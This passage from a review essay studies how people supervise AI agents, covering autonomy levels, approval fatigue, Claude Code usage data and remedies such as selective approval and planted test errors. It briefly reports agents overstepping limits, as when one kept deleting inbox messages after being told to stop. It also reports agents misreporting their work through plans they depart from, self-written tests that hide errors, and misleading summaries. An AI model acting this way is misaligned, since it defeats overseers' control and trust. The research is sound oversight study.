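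The older scales also assume that a person can judge a proposed action on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. For example, an agent might save a list of patients in a folder and, an hour later, ask to share the folder with a contractor. Each step is harmless alone, but together they disclose the patients' names, and the manager sees only the request to share the folder.

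### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. In its example, a user wants to know how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The paper follows this request through five levels, with the same model and tools each time.

| Level and user's role | What happens | How the user can intervene |
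|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans the research, reads the reports and analyses the data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises on request and completes code. | Controls everything |
| 2, collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads the reports, and the user analyses the data. | Can take over any part |
| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. | Can pause it, comment and ask for changes |
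| 4, approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments. It stops only for things like passwords, or to confirm the report's format. | Can approve or refuse when asked |
| 5, observer | The agent does everything and delivers a report. | Can read the logs and switch it off |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is easy to miss. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent proposes a short document in bullet points and asks for confirmation. The user can confirm in a moment and may never consider what else the report could have been. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at level 4, and think the level suits work with many low-stakes decisions.

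The supervisor's job also varies widely within level 4. One agent might ask for approval twice in an afternoon and another two hundred times, depending on which actions someone has marked as consequential.

### Whether autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Developers can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. This is clearly right as a statement about engineering. When the AI company Anthropic studied the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2026, the agent by default asked users to approve each action.

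It is harder to keep an agent at a low level as it gets faster. Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds over each step and the user takes 15 seconds to check it. A step takes 25 seconds with checking and 10 without, so a user who stops checking gets the work done 2.5 times as fast. If a new version takes only 5 seconds, a step takes 20 seconds with checking and 5 without, and the user who stops checking works four times as fast. In general, if the agent takes *a* seconds and the check takes *r*, dropping the check multiplies the speed by

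(a + r) / a = 1 + r/a,

which grows as *a* shrinks. A user who keeps checking gains little from the upgrade. If the new version also makes fewer mistakes, each check finds less.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners. One said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

There is some evidence that people hold capable agents back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code lengthened smoothly over several months. If capability alone determined autonomy, one would expect jumps at each new model. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But people let the longest runs grow a great deal in that time, so they may have been slow to grant more autonomy rather than unwilling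 to.

People also need a way to enforce a low level of autonomy other than asking the agent to comply. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

An agent's level of autonomy is therefore a design choice mainly for whoever controls its settings. A hospital can keep a fast agent at a low level of autonomy by preventing users from turning off the approval step, if it accepts slower work. If a company lets users turn approvals off, it sets only the starting level, which users can then raise.

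Feng and colleagues' proposed measure of autonomy blurs their distinction between autonomy and capability. An evaluator would first run the agent without a user, then gradually add help until it passed a set of tasks. The least help it needed would determine its level. An agent that always waits for approval would rightly get a low level. But so would an incompetent agent that never asks for anything, because it would fail the tasks when left alone.

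### Other scales, and what workers want

Anthropic's report summarises two other ways of classifying AI systems. Morris and colleagues (2024) rank systems by performance and generality, and treat autonomy as a separate decision about deployment, much as Feng and colleagues do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe an agent by its autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of its goals, and its generality. Such a profile would help a regulator compare a trading program with a household assistant. Feng and colleagues' levels are more useful for studying supervision because they specify what the user is supposed to do.

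The *Human Agency Scale* starts from the task instead of the machine. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, define five levels:

- **H1:** the agent handles the task alone.
- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input to do its best.
- **H3:** the agent and the person are equal partners and do better than either alone.
- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task.
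- **H5:** the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, researchers surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs, and asked 52 AI experts what agents could do. Workers on balance favoured automating 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. H3, an equal partnership between worker and agent, was the most common preference in 45% of occupations, and workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. When asked how they envisioned using AI, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings, most often because they doubted its accuracy or reliability.

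The survey is good evidence that workers distinguish between their tasks. Its support for equal partnership (H3) is less certain, because workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much they would prefer. H3 was "moderate", the middle of five answers. A worker might think a task needs a lot of human work and still wish it did not.

H3 also combines a way of sharing work with a claim about results, since it assumes that the partners together outperform either one alone. The 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI combinations found that, on average, they did not. A worker's preference for sharing a task does not make the pair more accurate.

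### How closely people watch

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though that threshold then fell a little. Agents have improved a great deal since, so long runs are probably more common now. But many users give an instruction, wait less than a minute and read the result, unlike an operator who watches a control panel for long periods when little happens.

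Experienced users were less likely to approve each action themselves. New users used automatic approval for all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These groups may have differed from the start, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times.

In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures count any human involvement, and they are probably too high because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes detected a person where there was none. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the term "human in the loop" gives an impression of safety without specifying what the person does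 or whether their involvement has any effect.

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests without scrutiny after seeing too many of them. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure of 93% for the share of requests that Claude Code users approve. That alone does not show fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval. Their own survey is more informative. Of 107 practitioners, who could choose several answers:

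- 48% said they read requests carefully;
- 34% said they skimmed them;
- 21% said they approved by default;
- 34% said they had become less careful over time.

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the last three figures may be too low.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the agent's request for approval was uninformative (some cases involved both). A request to run a file called "setup.py", for instance, looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains, so reading the request more carefully would not help much. The reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because they cover only cases in which damage occurred.

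### Plans and tests as proof

Many developers check an agent's work mainly after it has finished. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. The developers put a lot of work into setting limits and drafting plans with the agent at the start of a task, but they rarely watched it work and relied on shortcuts when checking its work at the end.

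One approach was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. A developer said he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did "in between". This saves a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from its plan. Some of the same developers complained that agents went off on tangents.

Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are much better evidence than a plan because they run the code, but their reliability depends on who or what wrote them. For example, an agent writing software to calculate drug doses might misread micrograms as milligrams. If it also writes the tests, it may enter the same wrong dose as the expected answer, and every test will pass. Several of the developers recognised this risk, and one argued that people should review the tests and be fully responsible for them.

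Developers also tended to trust agents more in areas they knew less about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said they "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, but the developers did not use them for all their work. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews do not show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who assign longer ones may supervise differently.

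### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so asking a person to supervise an agent gradually makes that person less able to do it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The user has to do their own work while also approving actions, checking results and foreseeing consequences.
2. Agents produce plans, reasoning and output faster than anyone can read them, so users resort to shortcuts.
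3. Users who rely on shortcuts get less practice at the task and at critical judgment, and both decline.
4. The user is then least prepared for the rare failure that matters most.

If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, it may create a feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly and so reward agents for producing plans that are easy to skim.

The steps have very different support, and much of it comes from research on other machines.

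| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence carried over |
|---|---|---|
| People approve without much scrutiny | Developers' surveys and interviews | Complacency in flight simulators |
| People lose track of what the system is doing | Developers' accounts of code they barely understood | Out-of-the-loop experiments, studies of drone operators |
| Skills decline or never develop | Students who used coding agents understood the code less well | Studies of pilots, doctors and people learning with chatbots |
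| Tired approvals make agents worse | None | Chatbot users prefer and trust models that flatter them |

The first claim is the best supported. For the third claim, Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students with coding agents completed more at first but understood less. That study concerns people who never acquired the skills, so it does not show that experienced supervisors lose theirs. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that recorded less connectivity in people's brains while they wrote essays with a chatbot. One would expect less brain activity during an easier task, so this is poor evidence of lasting harm.

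No study seems to have followed people supervising agents over several months and tested whether they catch fewer errors at the end. Without such a study, it is hard to tell a decline in ability from fatigue or lower effort. The difference matters because rest relieves fatigue but does not restore a reviewer's lost understanding of the code.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. Their slogan is best read as a plausible hypothesis about long-term use, based on a well-supported observation about approvals.

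### The case for selective supervision

Anthropic interprets its data much more favourably. Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving everything to watching and stepping in when needed, and that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. It therefore advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action.

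The survey by Salerno and colleagues gives this view some support. Of the practitioners surveyed, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more comfortable with read-only requests. This is roughly how a person with limited attention should divide it.

The agent can also help decide when a person is needed. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. However, an agent will not ask about a task it has confidently misunderstood, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

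The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of good supervision. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing it, while a user with automatic approval can only interrupt, so the two rates measure different things. Runs may also contain more steps once nobody has to approve them. If an experienced user's runs had four times as many steps, an interruption rate of 9% per run would mean fewer interruptions per step than a new user's 5%. Not every interruption corrects a mistake, either. About a third supplied missing information or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

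The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was more sceptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic also sells the agent it studied and benefits if regulators accept fewer approvals. But the company acknowledges an important limit, that software is unusually easy to supervise. A developer can test code and compare versions before releasing it, but the hospital manager cannot take back 37 letters once they are sent.

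The available evidence shows that experienced users supervise selectively. How well they do it depends on how many harmful actions they miss, and approval and interruption rates do not measure that.

### Asking only about consequential steps

The most popular remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor about its own product, say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. The product reviews actions automatically, which they say makes autonomy more a matter of degree than an on-or-off setting.

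Yan tested the idea on 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

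| | Approve everything | Model screens actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Getting fewer requests did not make people more careful. Those who wrote their own rules blocked the least, about 20 percentage points less than those who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until the agent asked, and then usually said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

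The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of approval fatigue. It took about 11 minutes, hardly long enough for anyone to tire, so asking less often might still help over a working week. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed. People may have approved some of the unrequested actions because they welcomed them, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved even in the group that saw every request. That explanation is less convincing for reading private messages, which 17 of the 23 people whose rules led to a request allowed.

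The software also has to recognise which steps are consequential. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by what they can do, and tested it on deliberately difficult examples. It let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. If the same error rates applied to 1,000 actions like those in the sample, the user would see about 47 approval requests instead of 1,000, and only 7 would concern irreversible actions. One irreversible action would go through without a request. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a developer with backups, but not for a hospital if the missed action deletes a patient's records. The classifier would also miss harm caused by a combination of individually harmless steps.

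Agents can also ask for confirmation at better moments. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress partway through a task instead of only at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch more errors when they check partway through, but a mistake caught halfway leaves less work to undo.

### Pauses, summaries and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues list many other remedies without testing them. Some deliberately slow the user down, for instance by asking them to record their own decision or answer the question "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving an important step. The best evidence for such techniques comes from experiments in which people received AI advice. The techniques reduced over-reliance, but people disliked them. If an agent demanded a written answer two hundred times a day, the answers would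 probably be careless, so the usefulness of pauses also depends on choosing the right steps.

A user who returns to an agent after an hour needs to know what it has done. Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related changes so the user can review them together. This should help with the folder problem, because the patient list and the request to share the folder would appear side by side. But if the agent writes the summary, the user is again relying on the agent's own account of its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of attacks that present reviewers with harmless-looking summaries. A separate program could compare each summary with the log of what the agent did. Designers should also test summaries before relying on them. Nuclear crews did better with displays of what individual devices were doing, but not with displays of automated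 procedures, which are closer to an agent's work.

Research on vigilance supports breaks and rotation, since rest restores some of the attention that people lose during a long watch. For people supervising agents, both remain a proposal. They seem best suited to people who review requests all day, and less useful to a developer whose typical wait is 45 seconds. Rotation also has a drawback, because the new reviewer has to learn what the agent has already done. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, and a reviewer who takes over in the middle of a long task would need similar time to catch up.

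Gan and Gan suggest planting errors to measure reviewers' skill. Planted errors would also help show which of these remedies work. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of baggage to check that screeners notice them. Similarly, a company could insert a known bad action into an agent's requests and record whether the user refuses it. The software would have to ensure that a planted action does nothing if the user approves it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to rate employees, which might lead people to refuse anything unusual.
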